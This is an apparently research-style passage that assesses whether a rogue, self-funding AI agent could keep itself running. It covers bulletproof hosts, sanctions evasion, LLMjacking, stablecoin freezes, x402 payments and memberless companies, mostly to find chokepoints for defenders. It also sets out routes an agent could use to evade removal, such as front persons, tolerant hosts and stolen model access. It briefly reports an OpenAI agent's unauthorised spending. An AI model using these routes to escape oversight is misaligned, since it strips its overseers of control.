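A bulletproof host protects its customers from removal, but it is also a customer of other companies, which can remove it. It needs internet addresses, which regional registries allocate in blocks and holders can lease or transfer. Its machines need space and power in a data centre. It also needs at least one upstream network, a larger carrier that tells the rest of the internet where to find those addresses and carries the traffic. If the host runs its own network, that network has a public number, which anyone can use to look up the carriers that serve it.

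Carriers that sell connectivity to abusive hosts can be a chokepoint. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* identified more than a dozen high-risk hosts that bought connectivity from the German carrier aurologic. One of them routed all eleven of its address blocks through aurologic alone, so losing that service would have cut it off until it found another carrier. Aeza, a Russian host already under US and British sanctions, routed about half of its address blocks through aurologic. Aurologic's chief executive has said in public forums that Aeza Group was not a contractual customer, that abuse volumes were low, and that the company investigates reports and complies with German law.

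Aeza's switch to aurologic also shows how easily a host can replace a carrier. In July 2024, investigators linked Aeza to a Russian disinformation network. By August, a British carrier had ended its contract with Aeza, and Aeza had announced it was working with aurologic instead. A ban on Aeza would have had to cover both carriers.

Registries can also refuse a host if they check who is applying. Recorded Future describes how someone registered a network in 2025 in the name of an uninvolved Hamburg software company, using a forged agreement. Checking public company records would have exposed the fraud.

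### The economics of MaxiDed

An abusive host with its own network is easy to spot because the abuse is concentrated under one network number. MaxiDed avoided this by having no network or addresses of its own. Dutch and Thai police shut it down in May 2018 and seized a database covering more than seven years, which Noroozian and colleagues analysed. They found that the database agreed with a police wiretap and archived copies of MaxiDed's web shop, although only 17 of 31 payments in a ten-day sample matched the payment company's records.

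MaxiDed was a marketplace where fourteen outside merchants listed servers belonging to ordinary hosting companies and stated which kinds of abuse each server allowed. MaxiDed found the customers, collected payment in advance and kept 20%. Customers bore the risk of removal because they got no refund if the hosting company shut a server down early.

Permission to commit abuse was cheap. The median monthly price of a physical server was $146 with permission and $95 without, and that of a virtual server (a share of a physical one) was $35 with permission and $25 without. The merchants offered 14,931 packages that allowed abuse but sold only about a fifth of them. MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over the whole period but kept only about $280,000, before paying for staff, offices and equipment. By 2017 it was losing money. Its owners made much more from a file-sharing site that ran on MaxiDed's servers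 and never paid its bills.

The records also show how often the hosting companies shut these servers down.

| Riskiest activity the server allowed | Median lease | Shut down early | Median days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 days | 15.7% | 10 |
| File sharing, streaming, adult content | 92 days | 18.2% | 23 |
| Private relays and download servers | 90 days | 23.0% | 28 |
| Gambling, link spam, counterfeit medicine | 61 days | 19.6% | 13 |
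| Scanning the internet for targets | 46 days | 15.4% | 3 |
| Forging the source of traffic, as in DDoS attacks | 31 days | 19.2% | 6 |

Customers with risky plans took short leases, so they had less to lose when a server went down. Most servers ran for the full period the customer had paid for.

These figures give a rough real-world value for μ, the removal rate in the race between starts and removals. If removals come at a constant rate, losing 19.2% of servers in 31 days is about 5% a week, and losing 18.2% in 92 days is about 1.5% a week. The illustrations of that race used rates of 40% and 70%. At 5% a week, an agent's population would grow if each instance started one new instance every 19 weeks. The estimate is crude because lease lengths varied, some customers extended their leases, and hosts may have become quicker at removing customers since 2018. But the removals were by 394 ordinary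 hosting businesses, so the estimate gives some indication of removal rates in the industry in general.

Blacklists did little to help. In 2017 the researchers found domain names on 906 addresses belonging to MaxiDed's customers, and the blacklist with the most of those addresses had 40.

Noroozian and colleagues looked for chokepoints throughout this supply chain. Fifteen hosting companies supplied half of the abuse-permitting servers sold, but merchants who lost those companies could have switched to hundreds of others. The merchants were a better target, because two of them offered 89% of the packages that allowed abuse. However, nobody could have identified them without MaxiDed's own records. In a sample of servers at reputable companies, the public address records listed a reseller or other intermediary for only 24% of them and never listed MaxiDed.

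The researchers thought this left two options. Police could take down the whole platform, as they did, though this is hard to repeat often. Or defenders could raise the platform's costs, since its margins were so thin that it might not survive even a small increase. The second option is plausible but uncertain, because MaxiDed might have passed the increase on to its customers. Some were already paying far more than the basic price. The riskiest packages had a median price of $174 a month, compared with $50 for packages that allowed no abuse. A few extra dollars a month for a virtual server also wouldn't matter much to an agent that was earning anything close to its running costs.

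### Sanctions and seizures since 2025

Governments have acted against bulletproof hosts repeatedly since early 2025.

| Date | Host | Action |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Zservers | US sanctions |
| May 2025 | Stark Industries | EU sanctions on the company and the two brothers behind it |
| May 2025 | FUNNULL | US sanctions |
| July 2025 | Aeza | US sanctions, followed by British ones in September |
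| November 2025 | CrazyRDP | Dutch police seized about 250 servers |
| November 2025 | Media Land | US, British and Australian sanctions |
| May 2026 | WorkTitans, a successor to Stark | Dutch investigators seized more than 800 servers and arrested two people |
| October 2026 | Virtualine | US authorities seized its domain name |

A sanctions designation forbids people in the sanctioning country to do business with the named firm or person. Aeza responded to its US designation by changing names. Within 24 hours of the US announcement, it began transferring IP addresses to a Serbian company registered only hours after it, according to Recorded Future. Part of Aeza's address space then appeared in a network whose number dated from July 10. By July 20, that network held more than 2,100 addresses, according to the security company Silent Push.

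Qurium's *Sanctioned, Still Connected* traced Aeza's addresses over four years. Antipov (2026) reports in *Семь бед — один ребрендинг* that Aeza's main network had about 6,400 addresses in late 2022, and that Aeza and a related company were using more than 137,000 in September 2026. Some of that growth came before the sanctions, and nobody has shown that all the addresses serve criminals. But the figures show that the sanctions failed to take away Aeza's address space.

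The EU's sanctions on Stark did more to expose its operation than to stop it, because the company began moving before it was listed. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* dates the first transfers to April 10, 2025, almost six weeks before the listing, and news of the listing leaked 12 days ahead. Krebs on Security's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) reports that some of Stark's resources went to a new Moldovan company, which investigators connected to the old one through a reused phone number.

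The customers' activity took longer to move than the paperwork. ELLIO's *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning* recorded it with decoy computers that log whoever probes them. Probes from Stark's old network continued through the summer of 2025 and faded out by autumn. A new network run by the Dutch company WorkTitans first appeared on August 5 and replaced it between August and October, roughly three months after the sanctions.

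After the seizure of WorkTitans' servers in May 2026, the probes continued at their usual daily rate. Eight days later, however, about a third of the address ranges that ELLIO had recently seen in use had disappeared from the internet, and none had resurfaced in another network. Eight days is a short time to judge by, since the previous move took months. TechRadar's *Bulletproof hosting service shut down in massive police sting* reports that a hardware seizure also took CrazyRDP offline. Police had made no arrests at that point, so whoever ran CrazyRDP was free to start again.

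Media Land was sanctioned and later lost its operator. Team Cymru's *MediaLand Isn't Dormant* examined a week of traffic data from January 2026, two months after the sanctions, and found the company's network still scanning for vulnerable devices and hosting fake delivery websites. The operator disappeared from criminal forums in late April, when he was under house arrest in Russia. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) checked 2,240 domains that had used his service before he disappeared. In June, 1,439 (64%) were still active, and 1,156 of those were still on machines known to belong to the service.

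Some of the other 801 domains would probably have disappeared anyway, because phishing sites rarely last long, and Intel 471 had no comparison group. The surviving sites mean that either someone else was running the service or it could run for two months unattended. Of the domains that moved, 84 went to Cloudflare, a mainstream American company. This was an improvement for defenders, because Cloudflare answers abuse complaints.

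According to the US Treasury, FUNNULL bought IP addresses in bulk from large cloud companies and sold them to the operators of investment-scam websites. Sanctioning such a firm puts legal pressure on hosts that want to obey the law, but they still have to recognise the firm when it returns under another name. Daily Security Review's *Aeza Group Sanctioned by U.S. Treasury for Enabling Cybercriminal Infrastructure* links Zservers to the ransomware group LockBit, which Media Land also supported, so customers of this kind evidently don't depend on a single host.

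Private companies can also get court orders to seize domains. In May 2025 a US court order allowed Microsoft to seize or block about 2,300 domains used by Lumma, a program that steals passwords. Such an order binds the companies that manage the domain names, so it works without cooperation from the criminals' hosting provider. But Lumma was spreading again within weeks.

The Virtualine case shows how long the earlier steps can take. *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) reports that authorities in three countries complained to Virtualine in January about a forum that sold sexual images of children. The company had boasted online about ignoring abuse reports. The seizure came nine months later and replaced Virtualine's homepage with a police notice. If Virtualine fares like the booters, it could be back within days, but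 with far fewer new customers.

### Stolen computing

An agent can avoid hosts' rules by hijacking other people's computers or model accounts. Criminals have mined cryptocurrency on hijacked servers for years, and they now hijack access to AI models, a practice known as LLMjacking. Hijacking would appeal to a self-funding agent because the victim would pay to run the model, so the agent would not have to cover that cost to break even.

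In October 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec reported an agent designed to carry out a full cyberattack without human intervention (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*). It takes over AI models that their owners have left exposed to the internet, then uses them to steal login details and mine cryptocurrency, according to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026). Human attackers built it for their own purposes, so it was not a rogue agent, but it is the closest known example of software that gets both its intelligence and its income from stolen machines.

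Other attackers have targeted the connections between companies and hosted models. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked*, reports that attackers are hijacking gateways, the servers that pass a company's requests to the models it pays for, to mine cryptocurrency. It is hard to say how common such attacks are. Antipov (2026), in *LLMjacking на марше*, cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by autonomous AI agents had grown to 2.5 times their earlier level, but they may have started from a very small number.

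One limit on this kind of theft is that the victim may notice the bill. If an agent with a stolen account for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 used ten million input tokens and one million output tokens a day, it would cost the victim $120 a day at list prices, or $3,600 a month. A small business would probably notice this on its first invoice, but a company that spends half a million dollars a month on models might not, since the theft would add less than 1%. Once the owner notices, they can cancel the stolen key immediately, which stops every copy of the agent that relies on it.

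Mining is also easier to notice than an agent because it uses as much processing power as it can get, which slows the machine and leads its owner to investigate. An agent's own program uses very little, since it mostly waits for answers from a model hosted elsewhere, and could stay on a neglected server for a long time. Theft also creates victims with a reason to complain, whereas an agent that pays for its server and does freelance work may have no victims.

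Owners of large AI processors have more reason to watch them. A server with eight H100s rents for about $526 a day, based on completed rentals, and a thief who uses it fully leaves no capacity for the owner's own work. Most companies that spend this much track which jobs are running and who started them. But companies don't always read these records. OpenAI, for example, took 13 weeks to find its agent's unauthorised spending.

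### Small programs and large processors

There is fairly strong evidence, from several kinds of abuse and several ways of measuring, that removal fails to keep determined customers offline when they run light programs. Servers from hosts that tolerate abuse cost little more than ordinary ones, only a few percent of these servers are removed each week, and many operators return within a day or two of a seizure. A light agent with copies at several hosts could probably survive this level of enforcement, which leaves the model company as the main gatekeeper.

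There is much less evidence about agents that run their own model on large processors. The customers in these studies mostly wanted to host websites, run relays or launch attacks, which ordinary servers can do. The criminal hosting business also looks too small to supply many AI processors. In its best year, MaxiDed had revenue of $733,000, enough to rent fewer than four eight-processor H100 servers for a year at current prices.

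Losing a server would also cost such an agent far more than it cost a MaxiDed customer. Six prepaid days on one of MaxiDed's riskiest servers cost about $34 at the median price. Six days on an H100 server cost about $3,200, or the income from 16 accepted freelance jobs at the Remote Labor Index's median price. The model would be easy to move, since a file that fills the server's 640 gigabytes of processor memory takes about an hour and a half to copy at one gigabit per second. Finding another provider with available processors, passing its checks and paying again would be harder.

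A large bill could also help the agent, because a host has more to lose by removing a customer who pays $16,000 a month than one who pays $35. The host may therefore be slower to act on a doubtful complaint. An agent that spent the month running its own model would also generate few complaints, because most of its work would stay inside the server. To find it, the host would have to ask what the customer was using the processors for, even though the bills were paid and nobody had reported harm.

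## Paying suppliers and cashing out digital money

An AI agent can hold digital money without anyone's permission, but most server hosts and other suppliers want dollars in a bank account. Suppose an agent has earned $16,000 in stablecoins, about the monthly rent of a server with eight H100 processors, and keeps them in a self-held wallet, to which only the agent has the key. If the host accepts only cards and bank transfers, the agent needs an off-ramp, a service that turns digital tokens into bank money, cards or cash.

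### From the wallet to the supplier's bank account

The agent would first sign a transfer of the tokens to an exchange, a company that trades them for ordinary money. The exchange credits the tokens to a customer's account, sells them and sends the dollars to a bank account, normally in the same customer's name. The customer then pays the host by transfer or card. Several gatekeepers can block the money along the way.

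| Gatekeeper | What it sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Token issuer | Every transfer of its token, by wallet address | Freeze the tokens at an address |
| Exchange | The customer's identity and the wallet that sent the tokens | Hold the deposit or close the account |
| Bank | The customer's identity and payments in and out | Hold a payment or close the account |
| Card issuer and card network | The cardholder, the seller and the amount | Decline the payment, cancel the card or act against the seller's bank |

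The exchange and the bank are the hardest steps for an agent, because both normally have to check a customer's identity before opening an account. The agent would need to use accounts held by a front person or a company. Some debit cards shorten the route by drawing on a token balance, because the card company sells the tokens at the moment of purchase and the host receives an ordinary card payment. But the card company also has to identify its customer.

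In the European Union, an exchange must also assess whether its customer controls a self-held wallet if a transfer to or from that wallet exceeds €1,000. A common test is to have the customer sign a message with the wallet's key. This catches a customer who falsely claims to control the wallet, but a front person working with an agent would pass because the agent could sign the message.

A customer blocked by one exchange can try another. Marino and Juels (2025) note in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that some exchanges enforce identity rules poorly or operate in countries without any. Such an exchange helps the agent only if it can still get dollars to the host. If the exchange's banks have dropped it, or the host's bank refuses its payments, the host remains unpaid and the agent's tokens are at greater risk than before.

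### Closing a wallet and freezing a balance

A wallet is essentially a secret key and an address derived from it. Creating one doesn't require an account with a company, so no company can close it. Thousands of computers keep copies of the blockchain, and they accept any transfer that has a valid signature, enough funds and a fee. Somebody would need to control most of the network to block a transfer reliably. Bitcoin and ether, the currencies built into the Bitcoin and Ethereum blockchains, have no issuer that could intervene.

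The issuers of the two main dollar stablecoins, USDT and USDC, can freeze the tokens at an address. A stablecoin is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and records how many tokens each address holds. The USDT and USDC contracts also keep lists of blocked addresses, each controlled by its issuer. Whenever someone tries to send tokens, the contract checks its list, and the transfer fails if the sender is on it. A blocked holder can still send ether from the same wallet, but not the stablecoin.

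An agent could avoid freezes by keeping its savings in ether and buying stablecoins only when a bill came due, but it would then bear the risk of ether losing value. If ether fell by 20% during the month, savings of $16,000 would shrink to $12,800 and the agent could not pay for its server. An agent near break-even can't absorb many losses like that, so it has good reason to hold stablecoins even though the issuer can freeze them.

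### How much issuers freeze, and when

In April 2026 Tether, the company that issues USDT, said it had frozen more than $4.4 billion in total, including over $2.1 billion connected to US authorities. It said it worked with more than 340 law enforcement agencies in 65 countries and had supported more than 2,300 cases. The freezes average about $1.9 million per case, over 100 times the monthly rent of the agent's server. Stablecoin issuers had blacklisted only about 5,700 wallets by the end of 2025, according to a count by the analytics firm Elliptic cited by the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog.

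Issuers can freeze funds quickly. After hackers breached the exchange Binance in October 2026, Tether and USDC issuer Circle froze about $2.3 billion within hours, according to Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*. Some of the frozen wallets did not belong to the hackers.

Stablecoin issuers can also leave a notorious wallet alone for months. ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency giant Tether is wildly profitable* describes one belonging to Huione, a Cambodian financial group that US authorities named as a money launderer in May 2025. Its transfers over several weeks to mid-October totaled at least $1.4 billion in USDT. Every transfer was public and Tether had the power to stop them, so the only missing condition for a chokepoint was Tether's willingness to refuse.

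The GENIUS Act of July 2025, which takes effect by January 18, 2027, requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze tokens and to do so when lawfully ordered. It also subjects them to anti-money-laundering rules like those for banks. US exchanges may offer a foreign issuer's tokens only if the issuer can obey freeze orders too. But an order must specify which tokens or accounts to block, so someone must first find the agent's wallet and have legal grounds to freeze it.

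*Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal, lists the usual causes of a freeze. Tether freezes tokens in response to law enforcement requests, US sanctions listings, and its own analysis of which wallets are closely linked to criminal money. Exchanges can also restrict a customer's USDT on their own. An agent that earned its money from freelance work would probably trigger none of these, unless a client had paid it with tainted tokens.

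If a freeze did happen, the agent would have trouble undoing it. A person can hire a lawyer and explain where the money came from, but an agent has no legal standing. A front person would have to claim the tokens and answer the questions, and many would rather give up $16,000.

### When suppliers take tokens

An agent whose host accepted stablecoins would not need an exchange or a bank. The host would still need both to convert the stablecoins into ordinary money for electricity, staff and rent. But the exchange and the bank would be dealing with an established company cashing out its sales, and would have little reason to ask about one buyer. Only the token issuer and the host could still refuse the agent.

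A host that accepts stolen tokens may have its own deposit frozen, so it may pay an analytics firm to screen incoming payments. Screening protects the host from stolen tokens, but it would not identify an agent that earned its tokens honestly.

Payment systems built for agents remove even the sign-up page. The one with the most traffic is x402, which Coinbase, an American exchange, introduced in May 2025. The name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", an error message that web protocols had long included but hardly used. A purchase works as follows:

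1. An agent asks a server for something, such as a data query.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price, and the token and address for payment.
3. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount and repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. A company called a facilitator checks the signature and the balance, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
5. The server delivers what the agent asked for. Some servers deliver before the transfer is final.

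The agent doesn't need a card or an account with the seller, and it can pay very small amounts. A standard online card payment in the US costs the seller 2.9% plus 30 cents, so the seller would lose money on a five-cent sale (Jin, Wu et al., 2026, *The Web4 Agent Economy*).

Payments through x402 still pass through gatekeepers. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, a security analysis by Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), found that three facilitators handled 71% of transactions, and that USDC made up 98.8% of the dollar volume on Ethereum-compatible blockchains. Sellers can switch facilitators fairly easily. Circle is a much better chokepoint, because it can freeze USDC whichever facilitator submits the payment. But Circle would have to recognise a rogue agent among customers who are nearly all software.

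### What x402 payments consist of

Promoters of x402 cite its transaction counts as proof that an economy of AI agents has arrived. To check what those transactions were, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, collected every x402 payment they could identify on Base, a blockchain run by Coinbase, from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026. The 136.7 million payments over those 280 days were worth $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each.

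The usual signs of fake trading are little help here, because real agents also pay at all hours, at regular intervals and in identical amounts. Wallets that share a single source of funds may also be legitimate, since companies that manage wallets for many agents fund them from one account. The researchers therefore grouped wallets that shared an unusual source of funds or a distinctive pattern in their addresses, then checked whether each payment left its group.

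| Where the payment went | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a group that no money left | 21.2% | $23.9 million | 54.1% |
| To a linked wallet, in a group that some money left | 63.8% | $7.4 million | 16.8% |
| To a wallet outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% | $12.8 million | 29.1% |

85% of the payments were fictitious or internal to linked wallets. Ling and colleagues call only the fictitious ones manufactured, because a company's internal transfers might reflect real sales recorded elsewhere. Genuine independent business totals at most $20.3 million, the sum of the last two rows. The lower limit is $187,861, the amount of outside payments that went to services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. Payments to unlisted services could raise that figure.

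At the H100 rental price used above, the lower limit would pay for a little over one eight-processor server for the whole period, and the upper limit for about 137 servers. Even the upper limit is small for an industry, and the range is too wide to tell from this data whether x402 could support many agents or hardly any.

Faking payments cost operators almost nothing. One operator, lnpay, put in $10,000 and spread it over 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a central wallet. That wallet took in $415,765, mostly the same money circulating repeatedly, and returned 98% of it to the source. The net cost was $6,917. Facilitators paid the network fees, which would come to about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments. Operators had a motive to fake payments because public rankings order services by number of transactions and some tokens are marketed on payment volume. Volume had its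 largest sustained fall when the largest facilitator began charging for each payment on January 1, 2026, though some operators were also winding down their campaigns that month.

There was just as little activity on the supply side. The catalogue listed 25,163 offers on Base, but these used only 811 payment addresses. Of those addresses, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned $10 or more.

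Jin and colleagues measured a later period on the same blockchain, the 30 days to early August 2026, and drew a more favourable conclusion, describing an active market in small services. They counted 11.6 million payments from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers, worth $639,049 in total and 5.5 cents on average. They confirmed that each payment happened but did not test whether buyer and seller were linked. Their count also treats every wallet that received money as a separate seller, although one operator can own thousands of wallets.

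The two studies are therefore compatible. If the shares that Ling and colleagues found also held in that month, between about $2,700 and $293,000 of the $639,049 was genuine independent business. The shares may have changed, particularly after facilitators started charging fees. Neither study covers hosts that take tokens through an ordinary checkout page, and those hosts may matter more to an agent that needs a server.

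### What happened when spammers lost their banks

The classic evidence that payments can be a chokepoint comes from sellers of counterfeit medicine and software who advertised through spam. Nearly all their customers paid by card. In a card payment, the seller's bank collects the money from the customer's bank through a network such as Visa and is liable if the customer later disputes the charge. A seller therefore needs a merchant account at a bank willing to take that risk.

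Few banks were willing to handle payments for sites advertised in spam. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) recall their earlier finding that three banks handled payments for the sites advertised in over 95% of the spam they studied. To identify the banks, the researchers had bought goods from the spammers and asked the card issuer which bank collected each payment. They had also looked at the spammers' hosts and domain names, which had many substitutes. A spammer could replace a domain in minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a bank could take weeks.

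The idea was tried in practice from late 2011, when brand owners began making test purchases and complaining to the card networks, which pressed the sellers' banks to close the accounts. McCoy and colleagues were already tracking 40 sales programmes through purchases of their own, and obtained the dates and targets of about 170 complaints. With few exceptions, a targeted account disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what the researchers found when they next tried to buy from a programme after one of its accounts had fallen out of use.

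| Next purchase | Medicine, no complaint | Medicine, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Went through a different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| Never succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

Complaints drove medicine sellers to other banks but did not put more of them out of business. Software sellers did much worse. One software maker had pursued every programme and every new account a programme opened, so any bank taking on such a client could expect trouble at once. A participant on a Russian-language forum announced that all the programmes for counterfeit software had closed, although two survived by dropping the complaining company's products.

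The software result rests on only 16 accounts. It may also overstate the damage, because some sellers had learned to recognise investigators and refuse their orders, and in this data a refused order looks the same as a lost bank. McCoy (2016) said in a conference talk that the processors serving counterfeiters were by then sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers. But screening buyers also drove away customers. When one medicine programme began demanding photo identification, an affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were going through.

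Losing an account was expensive even for sellers who found another. Processors that accepted high-risk sellers charged 10% or more of each sale, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop, and commonly held back another 10% for 90 to 180 days to cover disputes. A large programme could lose over $1 million in held-back money when a bank dropped it.

An agent selling to the public by card would face the same terms if a processor classed it as high-risk. On sales of $20,000 a month, it would pay $2,000 in fees and have $2,000 held back, leaving exactly the $16,000 its server costs. After six months the processor would be holding $12,000 of the agent's money, and could keep it if someone proved the account fraudulent. An agent paid in tokens would avoid these terms, but most consumers don't pay that way.

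The spammers' banks were a good chokepoint because investigators could find the right account with a single purchase. They could find the account of an agent that sold openly in the same way. To act against a seller, a card network also needs a rule that the seller has broken. Selling counterfeit software breaks one, but honest design work sold under a front person's name would count as a violation only if somebody discovered who was doing the work.

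### The Bybit theft and Garantex

Token payments leave less room for this kind of control. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, mostly in ether. They quickly swapped the stolen tokens that had issuers for ether, which nobody could freeze, then converted most of the ether to bitcoin and spread the bitcoin across thousands of wallets.

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported that two months after the theft, investigators could still trace 68.6% of the money, had lost track of 27.6% and had frozen 3.8%, or roughly $54 million. Few parties could stop the money even though most of it was publicly visible. The contrast with the Binance freezes has a lot to do with what the wallets held, since Tether and Circle can block their own stablecoins but have no power over ether or bitcoin.

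A loss of 3.8% would make payment more expensive rather than prevent it. Launderers also charge a fee. If the fee were 10%, an invented figure, and freezes took another 4% of the remainder, an agent would need about $18,500 in stolen tokens to pay a $16,000 bill. The fee would matter to an agent that earned its money at a thin margin, but less to a thief, who paid little for the tokens.

The frozen share might also be quite different for an agent. Bybit's thieves had to move more than a billion dollars while investigators all over the world watched them, which made it harder to cash out quickly. An agent with $16,000 would attract far less attention. But North Korea has years of experience and a network of human brokers who exchange tokens for cash. An agent would have to find such brokers and trust them not to keep the money.

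Garantex was an exchange in Moscow that served ransomware gangs and other criminals. The United States sanctioned it in April 2022, but it stayed in business for almost three more years. According to the US Justice Department, Garantex changed the addresses of its working wallets every day so that American exchanges would not recognise and block them.

In March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized Garantex's websites and servers. US authorities froze more than $26 million, and Tether blocked wallets that Garantex valued at about $28 million. These actions led Garantex to suspend its services the same day, after years of sanctions had failed to stop it.

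A new exchange called Grinex then took over Garantex's customers and credited them with A7A5, a token tied to the Russian rouble, to replace their frozen balances. Grinex had handled billions of dollars in transactions by the time the United States sanctioned it in August 2025, according to the US Treasury. A7A5 made sense for the customers because Tether had shown that it would freeze USDT on request, while the issuer of A7A5 had no reason to help Western police.

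An agent could also hold a token like that, but could not do much with it. An American or European host would not accept A7A5, so the agent would need someone to exchange it for dollars or USDT, and would again depend on the gatekeepers it was trying to avoid. Garantex's customers were in a better position because many of them wanted roubles or had business in Russia.

### Do tokens make agents harder to control?

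Marino and Juels argue that giving agents digital money creates harms that would not arise if agents used only bank money. Nobody can halt or reverse most token payments. Wallets carry no names, so it may be hard to find the agent responsible or even to tell that an agent was involved. An agent could also use a smart contract to promise payment for a job, including a criminal one. The worker would not have to trust the agent, because the contract is a program that pays automatically once its conditions are met. In most cases nobody can delete the program, so it could keep attracting victims or accomplices after the agent was shut down.

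Irreversible payments hurt agents too. Marino and Juels mention an agent called Lobstar Wilde that sent tokens worth $450,000 instead of a tip of about $100, and another, AIxbt, that an attacker tricked into handing over about $100,000. A bank might have recovered some of that money. One such mistake could wipe out a self-funding agent's savings and leave it unable to pay for its server.

The paper also gives the main counterargument, that public ledgers expose the people and programs that use them because every transfer is recorded permanently. A host that removed an agent could give investigators the address that had paid the bills, and they could trace the money back to the agent's clients and forward to its other suppliers. In the Bybit case, investigators could follow two-thirds of the stolen money even though professionals were trying to hide it.

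The x402 research also supports this reply. Ling and colleagues used only public data to link hundreds of wallets to a single funder and to find three others that had stopped paying themselves within the same two seconds. An agent that copies itself can be traced in a similar way. Each new instance needs money, and a direct transfer from its parent permanently links their wallets. Anyone who identified one instance could then look for the rest. Agents could use a mixer, which pools many users' tokens to hide who paid whom, but exchanges and analytics firms are suspicious of money from mixers.

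The ledger helps only if someone has a reason to check it. It shows addresses and amounts, and an agent's payments look much like those of any other automated customer. OpenAI did not notice for 13 weeks that its model had taken test tokens from a stranger's wallet. The x402 measurements did not establish who controlled most of the 457,400 paying wallets that could not be placed in any group.

Marino and Juels propose safeguards such as spending limits and wallets that need a human's signature as well as the agent's. These would not restrict an agent that had created its own wallet, but they could stop it from taking its owner's money when it left. It would then have to earn or steal enough to rent servers for its first month. If it paid for servers from its own wallet, investigators could trace the payments to an exchange or a hosting company and ask for the customer's details, which would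 normally lead them to the front person.

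## Legal identity, companies and contracts

An exchange or hosting company can usually name the front person behind an account because it asked for a legal person before opening the account. A legal person is a human or an organisation that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies and charities qualify, but software does not, because the law treats it as property.

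### Why suppliers want a legal person

Banks ask for a legal identity because the law requires it. Other suppliers ask because they take on risks that continue after they are paid. A landlord gives up control of a building for years and needs someone to pursue if the tenant stops paying. A carrier relies on the shipper to declare what is in a crate and to pay the fine if the declaration is false. A cloud company that reserves hundreds of processors for one customer is in much the same position as the landlord. If the customer pays a week ahead, the supplier risks little and may not care who the customer is. The lack of a legal identity therefore restricts an agent's small prepaid purchases much less than its leases and credit.

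*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) describes a program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom in bitcoin. The program could commit the crime and collect the money without a legal identity, but it could not lease property, open a bank account, sue anyone, or buy goods online and have them shipped. It might invent a human identity, but somebody could expose the fraud at any time. Business partners also expect to meet the same human again, whereas a company can send a different person to each meeting without arousing suspicion.

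A company could also contest a freeze on its stablecoins in court, which an agent cannot do. In the United States, companies have some constitutional protection against searches.

### When software makes the contract

American law accepts contracts that software makes without a human reviewing them. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 upholds such a contract if the software's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) cites the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, which treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, its user bears the same legal consequences as with any other faulty tool.

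A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages.

These rules are hard to apply to a rogue agent, because nobody is using it. If an agent rented a server against its developer's wishes, a court would have to decide whether the contract bound anyone. The host might have nobody to sue for unpaid rent, but it could close the account, and the agent could not sue over it.

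Under the Restatement, someone who signs a contract on behalf of a principal normally becomes a party to it if they know the principal cannot make contracts. A front person who signed for an AI would then owe the rent.

Who pays for harm to third parties is less settled. Bayern suggests that a designer who releases an unreasonably dangerous system could be liable for negligence, as could people who help keep a physically dangerous one running. The risk of liability might give a host a reason to act on complaints. Bayern also thinks that courts could order the system's cryptographic keys seized, and sees no reason to bar a victim from suing the system itself if a judgment could be enforced. The argument is exploratory, and a victim would still have to find the designer or the keys.

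### The company with no human members

Bayern's better-known argument is that an algorithm may not need legal personhood of its own, because it could control a company that already has it. The company would be a limited liability company (LLC), an American form with few fixed rules about management. Its operating agreement, a private contract that sets out how the company makes decisions, could commit it to follow a program's output. The LLC's owners, called members, could normally change the agreement and take back control, so the question is whether an LLC can exist without members.

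A model statute that several states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. The 90-day rule is not on the statute's list of provisions that an operating agreement cannot override. Bayern concludes that founders could therefore waive the rule and create a company that operates indefinitely without members, though the omission may be an oversight. Only one state would need to allow this, because American courts generally judge a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it was formed.

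Bayern thought such companies could be useful, for example to run vending machines at low prices without having to make a profit for an owner. In return for allowing them, a state could charge an annual fee, require an electronic address for lawsuits, and let the company operate only while it paid any judgments against it.

LoPucki calls Bayern's reading of the statutes "questionable" but reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Most American company forms allow one company to own or manage another, so a company can satisfy the law without a human at any level. As a partial test, LoPucki formed a Delaware corporation managed by another company instead of a board of directors, and the state granted the charter. This is limited evidence, because a filing office's acceptance of a document does not establish that a court would uphold it.

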